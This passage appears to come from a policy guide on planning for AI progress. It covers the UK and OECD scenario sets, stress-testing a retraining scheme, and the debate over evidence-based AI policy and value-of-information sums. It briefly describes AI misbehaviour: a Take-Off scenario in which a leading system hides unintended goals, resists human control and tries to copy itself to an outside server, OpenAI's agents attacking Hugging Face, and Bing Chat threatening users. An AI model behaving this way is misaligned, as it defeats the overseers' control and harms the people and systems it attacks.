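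Officials should also keep track of the conditions a forecast depends on. The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so a government deciding whether to slow it should not treat them as predictions of what will happen after it decides. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI systems reached certain hypothetical results. A government can use answers like these when one of the results occurs, without having to agree beforehand on when that will be.

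A conditional forecast does not necessarily show what effect a policy would have. Forecasters might say that a serious AI incident is more likely in years when a government passes an emergency AI law, even if the law makes incidents less likely, because governments pass such laws when they are already worried. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which makes forecasts much cheaper. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, the systems did significantly worse, and experts still thought they were behind top superforecasters.

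Several observations should change a planner's expectations:

- If the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google starts doubling every few months, Naam's main objection becomes much weaker.
- If METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful, models are improving at the judgement that research requires.
- If Anthropic's index returns to about 15 points a year, the recent acceleration was probably temporary.
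- If investors cut spending on computing power, forecasts that extend past growth should move later.
- If independent researchers with access to another developer's data find a similar acceleration, the result no longer depends on one company and one heavily edited report.

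## Scenarios: how governments build and use descriptions of possible futures

Forecasts of AI progress differ widely, so a government that plans around a single date will probably pick the wrong one. It can instead plan with scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of possible futures. Officials use them to test plans, not to predict what will happen.

A scenario is more useful than a guess when its parts are consistent with each other. If officials imagine a future in which AI does most office work while income tax revenue keeps rising, they have to explain who is still earning salaries. They may find a good explanation, or discover that their plan depends on two things that can't both happen.

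### How the UK built its first set

The UK government wanted scenarios in time for its AI summit in November 2023. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built them with more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government, and describes the process in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

The team first listed 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict, such as whether developers would run short of computing power and how much global conflict there would be. It then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

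For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, for example, one outcome was that big technology companies own most systems and control who can use them, and the other was that many small companies and open-source developers run their own. The five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of outcomes, all of them possible scenarios.

Some of those combinations make little sense. To find them, the team used a method called morphological analysis. They compared each outcome with the outcomes of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and looked for pairs that were unlikely to occur together. Rejecting a pair rules out every combination that contains it. For example, if the team decided that people would not make heavy use of very unsafe AI, 2³ = 8 combinations would be ruled out, because the other three uncertainties can still vary.

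After this step, 13 combinations remained. The experts voted on them, and the team chose five that were varied and interesting enough to develop into full stories.

This method is quick and forces people to explain why they reject a future. But it removed futures that seemed implausible to experts in 2023, and a surprise would probably look implausible beforehand. The vote also did not select the most likely or most dangerous futures. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it worked fast to meet the summit deadline and may have missed some evidence or points of view.

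### The June 2026 revision

GO-Science rewrote the scenarios with AISI and the UK's science and technology department, using largely the same method. It made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because a country can use AI heavily without many people losing their jobs. It also gave each scenario a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Six uncertainties with five possible scores give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A computer could test a plan against thousands of them, but people can only discuss a few, so there are again five scenarios:

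- **Slow Burn:** AI progress slows after 2028, and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best ones, and criminals make wide use of them.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI has the same abilities as in Augmented Growth, but companies use it to replace workers, and most of the profits leave the UK.
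- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system hides goals that its developers never intended.

The first and last differ most in capability:

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1: AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work | 5: AI outperforms experts and speeds up its own development |
| Distribution and access | 3: prices fall, and open models narrow the gap with the best | 2: a US public-private partnership controls the best systems |
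| Security | 4: defences generally keep up with attackers | 1: the leading system secretly resists human control |
| Adoption | 1: people use AI widely but give it little autonomy | 4: organisations adopt it fast, even in critical systems |
| Labour displacement | 1: mostly junior and routine jobs disappear | 5: only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
| Global cooperation | 3: rivalry continues without serious escalation | 1: an arms race is as tense as the Cold War |

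A high score can be bad, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI replaces many workers. A score of 1 means the lowest level that GO-Science thinks plausible for 2030, so even AI with a capability score of 1 writes nearly all code. The scores are rough judgements. For example, Slow Burn has a 3 for distribution in the main text but a 2 in an annex.

The five scenarios leave out some important futures. The only one with a capability score of 5 also has the lowest security score, so officials can't easily tell which of its problems come from very capable AI and which from AI that nobody controls. The 2023 set had two scenarios with highly capable AI, one where it was fairly safe and one where it was unsafe, but GO-Science merged them because they overlapped.

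The revised set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but people make little use of it. GO-Science accepts that this could happen, because laws, costs or public distrust could hold adoption back. A department planning its budget around savings from AI should probably write that scenario for itself.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD's scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, differ mainly in what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues describe each one with nine indicators of ability, which the OECD developed with more than 50 outside experts. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

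| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if it slows | 2030 if it continues | 2030 if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
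| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acting as a robot in the real world | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

AI's abilities may improve at different rates, so each scenario has two variants. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI keeps improving at tasks done on a computer but still handles physical objects badly. A ministry that hopes robots will help in care homes should pay more attention to that variant than to the average pace of progress.

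Hobbs and colleagues also put numbers on the scenarios, starting from METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks. If progress continues, every doubling takes as long as the last. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. When the length of a doubling changes at a steady rate,

time for n doublings = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

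where d is the length of the first doubling and r is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. When r is 1, the time is simply n × d. With a first doubling of seven months, the results are:

| Scenario | r | Time until tasks are 16 times longer | Time until tasks are 256 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 1.3 | 43 months | 167 months |
| Progress continues | 1 | 28 months | 56 months |
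| Progress accelerates | 0.9 | 24 months | 40 months |

Steady and accelerating progress would still look much the same after two years, because they reach the first milestone only four months apart. An official who waits for clear data on which is happening may therefore have little time left to act on it.

The accelerating case also shows the limits of such rules. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues stop the calculation at tasks that take a month, and call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. With 30% instead of 10%, their most advanced scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it would arrive in 2034.

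Some of the numbers in the OECD paper were out of date almost as soon as it was published in February 2026. In the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues, AI can complete software tasks 4 hours long by mid-2030 if progress stalls, and 2 days long if it slows. They count a day as 24 hours of work, so 2 days is more than a working week. METR's estimate for February 2026 was already about 12 hours, which is three times the figure for stalled progress and two doublings short of the figure for slower progress. Officials can still use the four scenarios, but they need to start them from a longer task length.

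The evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, but they are not necessarily equally likely. When asked what they expected by 2030, experts mostly gave answers that matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. Some also thought acceleration was plausible, and others doubted that AI would reach human ability even over decades.

The UK set, published four months later, has no scenario in which progress stalls. Even in Slow Burn, AI improves until 2028 and ends up well ahead of 2026 systems. The two projects otherwise cover a similar range, but they are not independent. Hobbs is listed as an outside expert who reviewed or advised on the UK scenarios, and the experts the OECD interviewed included an AISI researcher.

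### Testing a plan against several futures

GO-Science recommends that policy teams stress-test their plans against each scenario and record where the plans fail, who gains or loses, and what would need to change.

Suppose a government wants to pay for 50,000 college places a year, at £8,000 each, to teach office workers who lose their jobs to AI how to check and manage AI systems. The scheme costs £400 million a year, whether or not every place is filled. The scenarios describe the direction of events, but officials have to supply the figures themselves. The ones below are invented:

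| Each year | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers who lose their jobs | 30,000 | 80,000 | 600,000 |
| New jobs open to trainees | 10,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Trainees who get one of these jobs | 10,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per job filled | £40,000 | £8,000 | £20,000 |

A team that considered only Augmented Growth would approve the scheme. In Slow Burn, at least 20,000 places would be empty. In Transformation Economy, the colleges would turn people away. They would also train too many people for the wrong work, because most new jobs in that scenario need physical skills or human contact.

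The team could start with 10,000 places, which would fill and lead to jobs in all three scenarios. Its contracts could let colleges add places, or switch to care and construction courses, at short notice. But in Augmented Growth, the smaller scheme would leave out another 40,000 people who would have found jobs through the training. The team also has to decide in advance which figures would justify expanding, or it may expand too late.

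### Working back from a preferred future

Backcasting starts with a future that officials want and works back to the present, unlike stress-testing, which starts with a plan. Ministers might like the part of Augmented Growth in which people keep supervising AI. If they wanted 60,000 people in such jobs in 2030, colleges would have to teach them in 2029, employers would have to agree on a qualification in 2028, and someone would have to start designing it in 2027.

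The team then separates the steps the government controls, such as funding, from those it can only influence, such as whether employers accept the qualification. Backcasting is good for finding early deadlines that a team would otherwise miss, but less good for showing that the steps will lead to the chosen future, because companies may still replace the supervisors.

### Planning for shocks

In contingency planning, officials use scenarios to ask what they would do if something unexpected happened. GO-Science suggests looking for policies that might fail, trends that might end and events that nobody expects. One of its examples is a welcome surprise, in which countries around the world support common safety standards. Officials seldom prepare for good news, but a government with no proposal ready could miss such an opportunity.

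An obvious shock to the training scheme would be a fall in the value of AI companies, which happens in 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Employers might stop hiring just as the first trainees finish. The government could prepare by agreeing which public bodies would hire some of the trainees.

### How a health department used the scenarios

England's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios to its own work. According to the case study that GO-Science published, the department chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and looked at how each would affect patients, staff, health services, social care and inequality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were believable and what was missing.

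The department assumed that AI would become highly capable because its main question was how the health service would use and govern advanced AI. This saved effort but removed the two scenarios in which progress slows. One of these, Slow Burn, would be the hardest for a hospital that had trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans. By leaving that scenario out, the department lost a way to test the assumption behind its other scenarios.

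### Putting officials inside a scenario

In a scenario exercise, officials play roles, receive news in stages and have to decide before they know all the facts, whereas officials who read a scenario can take their time and discuss every option. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held such an exercise in 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

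The Hugging Face breach would make a good exercise. Players could start with the news that someone had broken into the company's systems, and decide whether to warn banks and hospitals. In the next round, organisers would reveal that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. Players who had already blamed a foreign state would have to deal with the consequences.

An exercise like this can expose problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as two departments that each expect the other to contact the company. It is weaker evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis, because the players know that nobody will get hurt and they mostly face problems that the organisers thought of. One group's decisions on one afternoon are also a poor guide to what another group would decide.

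### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Neither the UK nor the OECD says how likely its scenarios are, which makes it hard to decide where to spend money. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage, but only in a future like Take-Off. It is worth buying if that future is more than 5% likely. Without a probability from the scenarios, an official has to rely on a private guess, which colleagues may never see or question.

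Putting a probability on a whole scenario can make it look too unlikely to plan for, even when something much like it might well happen. Each UK scenario combines outcomes for six uncertainties. If each outcome had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. It makes more sense for officials to estimate the chance of the parts that matter to a decision. For the £100 million precaution, they only need to judge whether the chance of the damage is above or below 5%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

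More data can't show exactly what 2030 will be like, but the test results of early 2026 made it much less likely that AI would stay at its 2025 level. GO-Science's argument that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty is therefore too strong.

The UK document still contains some judgements about likelihood. One of its key findings is that a few large companies will probably still dominate frontier AI towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, however, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A careful reader could conclude that GO-Science thinks Open Frontier is less likely than some of the other scenarios, but it would have been more helpful for GO-Science to say so directly.

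### When a story feels like a prediction

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In the scenario Take-Off, for example, a leaked memo suggests that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. A minister may remember the memo but forget that the scenario was one of five, and then prepare for that exact event instead of for loss of control in general.

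Dramatic harms may also attract more attention than gradual benefits. When researchers discussed the 2023 scenarios with members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities and thought safety mattered more than capability. The Government Office for Science says this study was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and officials may react differently.

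GO-Science says repeatedly that its scenarios are not predictions, but it also tells readers to suspend disbelief to some extent. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, because people learn little from a story they refuse to take seriously. Testing a plan in several scenarios protects better against treating one as a prediction than a warning at the front of the document does, because officials then have to deal with futures that contradict one another.

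### Leaving out UK policy

The UK scenarios deliberately leave out any new action by the UK government. If a scenario already contained a law on AI testing, officials could not use it to see what difference the law would make. The 2023 set acknowledges that the government is implausibly inactive until 2030. It also leaves out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts consulted thought that reaching one would take government action.

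None of the scenarios includes a government intervention, so they are a poor guide to how things will probably turn out. GO-Science warns that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention". The scenarios can illustrate that warning, but they can't show that a particular intervention would prevent the harm.

The scenarios are not completely separate from UK policy either. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, so the scenario seems to assume a UK policy. Officials testing a proposal for international standards would need to remove that agreement from the scenario first, or they would count its benefits twice.

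### Scenarios that arrive late

The first set is dated January 2024, but GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025. In the low-capability extreme for 2030, AI systems could only respond to requests, with people overseeing them. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little help, so the low end of the range had become obsolete more than three years before 2030.

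GO-Science tries to limit this problem by describing broad outcomes for 2030, such as which tasks people still do better than AI, instead of tracking individual models. That should help the scenarios last longer, but they still need regular updates. A department that used the 2023 set in early 2026 would have been preparing for some futures that were no longer possible.

### Do scenarios change decisions?

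GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to test their policies and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. This is GO-Science's own account, and it is evidence that officials use the scenarios but not that they make different decisions because of them. The health department's case study gives more detail about how officials worked, but it does not name a policy that the department changed, dropped or adopted because of the scenarios.

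Conclusions from scenarios can also be too general to affect a decision. The Government Office for Science used the 2023 set to identify three areas where action looked useful in any future: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and working more closely with other countries. All three are sensible, but most officials could have thought of them without the five scenarios. A more specific test can help. In the training scheme, such a test gives the team a reason to buy fewer places and write a different contract.

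Departments could find out fairly cheaply whether scenarios change teams' plans. Before a scenario workshop, each team would write down its plan, its budget and the assumptions it was most sure of. Afterwards it would record what it changed and why, and a year later someone outside the team would check whether the changes had lasted. If enough teams were waiting for a workshop, GO-Science could choose at random which ones went first and compare their plans with those of the teams still waiting.

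## When to act and when to wait for more evidence

Scenarios can show officials that a rule would help in one future and do harm in another, but not whether to pass it this year. Almost everyone in the AI policy debate says policy should follow the evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is limited.

### The case for evidence first

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. He wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements, then criticises them.

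Some argue that a government should have strong evidence before passing a rule that commits it heavily, for three reasons. Rules impose burdens even when the danger turns out not to exist. Officials who do not understand a danger will probably write a rule that fails to address it. Rules are also hard to remove once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them.

The second premise has good historical support. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Even if the full cost was several times higher, the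 bill would not have covered the model.

The third premise is weaker, because a legislature can give a law an expiry date. The argument also leaves open where the evidence will come from. Newsom responded by requesting the California report, in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended measures that generate evidence. Bommasani and 16 co-authors had earlier written that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. The two positions are compatible, because a disclosure rule can generate evidence without being highly committal.

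### When a demand for evidence serves delay

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, but the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but not one that consistently describes its members in slightly worse terms.

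A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch. If each flight had the same independent chance of disaster, nine successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

People may also ask for more evidence because they want to delay action. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies sowed doubt about the science and said that governments needed more evidence before acting. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run such a campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

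These cases show that the tactic can work, but not that people who ask for evidence about AI are using it. Someone defending a harmless product would say much the same things. The tobacco companies also hid evidence from the public, whereas for many AI risks nobody has good evidence yet. A fairer test is whether someone who asks for evidence supports measures that would produce it. Someone who opposes a restriction because there is too little evidence, and also opposes a disclosure rule that would supply it, is in effect asking for delay.

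Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote Bommasani's earlier article had industry affiliations that it did not list. The omission is a reason to read the article carefully, but it isn't evidence that the article is wrong.

Companies could also win influence by giving officials more technical material than anyone else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) checked for this in public comments to US federal agencies. Businesses did not supply more technical information or cite formal research at higher rates than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. There was also little sign that companies use public comments to share what only they know. The study covers only public comments, so it can't rule out influence through private lobbying.

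Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance about a danger can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because process rules help people learn.

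They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025, while the UK and the United States each had only a government AI institute. American states have since passed several of the others.

Disclosure duties can reward companies that test less, so Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of process rules practically negligible. One of their measures might help, since it would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. A developer that had avoided testing for problems would then look worse than one that had found some.

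### Precaution when the harm is permanent

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may need to act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it is real. Its strictest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone shows that the activity is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm a ban can do. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, through air pollution from the fuels people burned instead.

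The European Union uses a milder version, in which officials weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting, and not only the economic ones. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2000 European Commission statement that proportionality cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis, and a court ruling that put health, safety and the environment before economic interests.

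Another version, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", covers worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this principle justifies regulating AI even without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence.

Arguments from catastrophe can justify too much. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. The stakes are then infinite on both sides, so the calculation gives no answer.

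Winter and Bullock prefer to rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is reassuring about ordinary harms, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that could destroy a civilisation, because no surviving society would have such a case in its history.

Precaution is easiest to defend when people can describe how a permanent harm would happen and can prevent it at limited cost. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example. A worldwide halt to AI research would need much more evidence, because it would cost far more and governments might not be able to enforce it.

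### Resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into limiting the damage when something goes wrong. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past records to use, as car insurers do, and can't work out the odds as poker players can from the cards. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

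Their other main premise is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do. A 2026 follow-up published by the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. But an attacker with a capable model still needs materials, equipment or a weakness to exploit. Governments can strengthen defences at those later steps, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software, and this also protects against attackers who do not use AI.

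They offer a precedent from cybersecurity. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale that no person could match, and defenders came to rely on them. They accept that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that at one stage 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

Resilience is a less convincing answer to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. They write that if it tried to steal them, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so dangerous systems would fail long before anyone trusted them with important decisions. OpenAI did eventually contain its agents that attacked Hugging Face, which fits the argument, but it did not find evidence of the attack until a week after it ended.

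Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their case against drastic intervention does not apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes.

### Where the camps agree

Some people in each of these camps support protecting whistleblowers, reporting serious incidents and requiring developers to disclose more about risks. People who disagree about almost everything else also support audits and legal protection for outside researchers. Some people belong to more than one camp. Narayanan, for instance, co-wrote the article on evidence standards that Casper and colleagues criticise.

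Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite premise but reach similar conclusions. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier ones. But its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because it matters more not to slow down defences if the technology is abnormal.

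Winter and Bullock argue for starting on the agreed measures early because a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to test models. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it will probably have to regulate in a hurry and do it badly.

Agreement has not been enough to produce federal law in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a policymaking process with too many points where someone can block a measure. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules, where it helps to calculate what might be gained and lost by waiting.

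### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much officials can expect a decision to improve if they get a piece of evidence first. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and fully prevents a harm that would cost £100 million. Officials think there is a 12% chance that the danger is real, in which case the harm will happen unless they buy the safeguard.

Acting now costs £10 million, while doing nothing costs £12 million on average (0.12 × £100 million). Officials with no way to learn more should therefore buy the safeguard.

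Now suppose a free study will show for certain whether the danger is real. If the result comes in time, officials will need the safeguard in only 12% of cases, so its average cost falls from £10 million to 0.12 × £10 million, or £1.2 million. The study is therefore worth £8.8 million.

But the harm may come before the result. If q is the chance that a real danger strikes before the study ends, then, in millions of pounds,

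cost of waiting = 0.12 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 1.2 + 10.8q

Waiting costs less than acting now as long as q is below 8.8/10.8, or about 0.81. The limit is this high because there is an 88% chance that the safeguard would be a waste of money, and the study would show this.

Real studies make mistakes. If this one misses half of real dangers but never raises a false alarm, the cost of waiting is

0.12 × (100q + 55(1 − q)) = 6.6 + 5.4q

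and the limit falls to about 0.63. If the study missed more than about 81% of real dangers, it would be worth nothing, even with no risk of harm in the meantime. Officials should then buy the safeguard even after an all-clear, so no result could change their decision. Poor elicitation can make a test of dangerous capabilities this unreliable.

### When a choice cannot be undone

The basic sum assumes that the government never gets its £10 million back and that money can measure the harm. Changing either assumption can reverse the answer:

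| Case | Waiting is cheaper if q is below |
|---|---|
| The study is conclusive | 0.81 |
| The study misses half of real dangers | 0.63 |
| The study is conclusive, and if it finds no danger the government can repeal the rule and recover £8 million | 0.16 |
| The study is conclusive, but the harm would cost £1 billion | 0.07 |

In the third case, acting now costs only 10 − 0.88 × 8, or about £3 million on average. A rule that is easy to repeal therefore strengthens the case for acting early, as does a more severe harm. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it could benefit both people who fear entrenched rules and people who fear permanent harm.

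Deaths are permanent, and no sum of money fully accounts for them. But a rule can also do permanent damage, for example by delaying a medicine that would have saved lives.

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. Studies with realistic figures typically favour early action. Either case could apply to AI. Researchers can test a new model within weeks, which favours waiting, but a released open model cannot be recalled, which favours acting early.

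*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that if a harm spreads exponentially, intervening late can cost orders of magnitude more than intervening early. If the number of infected computers doubled every day, a ten-day delay would leave about 1,000 times as many to repair.

Governments can sometimes use a temporary safeguard while they wait for a study to finish. If it costs £3 million and works until the study ends, the average total is 3 + 1.2, or £4.2 million. That is much cheaper than buying the permanent safeguard now, and it is cheaper than waiting unprotected if q is above about 0.28. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for companies adopting AI, which can run a small pilot before they commit. It also cautions that waiting preserves an option only if the decision-maker will be able to use it later. A government without legal powers or trained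 staff may be unable to act when the study ends.

### Evidence that only real use can provide

The calculation also assumes that a study can answer the question while everyone waits, but some harms appear only when many people use a system. A laboratory study could not easily have shown, for example, how years of using chatbots affect the way teenagers learn to write.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* finds that when regulators learn mainly from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that harms are discovered sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology when they discover a problem. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. If the potential damage is large and grows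 with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on different assumptions about learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model, where a company learns about a technology by expanding it and as time passes, but cannot reverse an expansion. They find that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

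A regulator might cap access to a new AI model at 1,000 vetted organisations in the first month and raise the cap if no serious problems appear. The cap works even when the company knows more than the regulator. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it does so that it can still change course if bad news arrives, which also benefits society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result does not specify what the cap should be. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly, which would be impossible for a model that anyone can download.

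*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out conditions under which a short pause in AI development reduces total risk more if it starts later. This could happen if safety researchers learned more from studying more capable models. But the risk may pass the highest level society is willing to accept before a later pause begins.

### When people dispute the probability

Officials may agree on every cost and still disagree about the 12%. If p is the probability that the danger is real and the study is conclusive, waiting is cheaper than buying the safeguard when

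q < (1 − p) / 9p

The limit is 0.81 when p is 12%, 0.26 when p is 30%, and 0.11 when p is 50%. If one official puts p at 12% and another puts it at 50%, both would wait if q were 0.05 and both would act if q were 0.9. They would disagree if q were 0.4, and more debate about the cost of the safeguard would not help them agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can justify any of these values of p. They may be right, but officials can still use the formula to check whether a disagreement about p affects the decision. If it does, they need a way to choose without agreed probabilities, which the next section covers.

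### How much evidence each kind of policy needs

A policy pays for itself if the harm it is expected to prevent is worth more than the policy costs. For a harm of £100 million, a policy that costs £1 million has to cut the chance of harm by at least one percentage point. The costs below are invented, but the order broadly follows the distinctions that Casper and colleagues and Winter and Bullock draw:

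| Policy | Cost | Cut in the chance of harm needed | What officials should know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | £0.1 million | 0.1 points | Developers probably hold useful information that officials lack |
| Independent audits | £0.5 million | 0.5 points | Auditors can check the claims that matter |
| Temporary limit on a model's release | £3 million | 3 points | There are signs of a particular danger, and the extra time will be useful |
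| Permanent safeguard | £10 million | 10 points | The danger is likely enough, and the safeguard works |
| Ban | £40 million | 40 points | The danger is very likely or very severe, the ban is enforceable, and nothing milder would work |

If the chance of harm is only 12%, the ban can cut it by at most 12 points, which is too little to justify the ban's cost. But if the harm would cost £1 billion, a cut of only 4 points would be enough. Strong evidence about how severe a danger is can therefore make up for weaker evidence about how likely it is.

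Reporting duties need the least evidence to justify because the burden on companies can be so small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email each every few months. But a reporting duty prevents harm only if someone reads the reports and can act on them.

A policy's name doesn't reliably show where it belongs in the table. A two-week ban on releasing one model may impose a smaller burden than a permanent licensing system. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a policy should need stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. An emergency order against all open models would do all three, while a law requiring companies to report serious incidents would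 do none of them, or at most place a mild burden on people who are not directly responsible.

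## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

A robust policy performs acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Officials can therefore agree on one even when they disagree about how likely each future is.

Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making, a method for finding robust policies. It takes scenario planning further by using a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method, warns in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast.

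### How the method works

Most planners first forecast the future and then look for the policy that suits it. In Robust Decision Making, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures that would make it fail:

1. They frame the decision with officials, listing the goals, the policies to compare and the uncertain factors nobody in the room controls. They set a plausible range for each factor and build a model that connects the factors and policies to results.
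2. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They use a search program to find a short description of the conditions in which a policy fails, such as "high population growth and expensive equipment".
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, or invent a new one, and run the simulations again.
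5. They show officials what they would gain and lose with each remaining policy, and the officials choose.

Analysts may also search the full range of futures for cases that would overturn their conclusion. If they find any, they go back to an earlier step.

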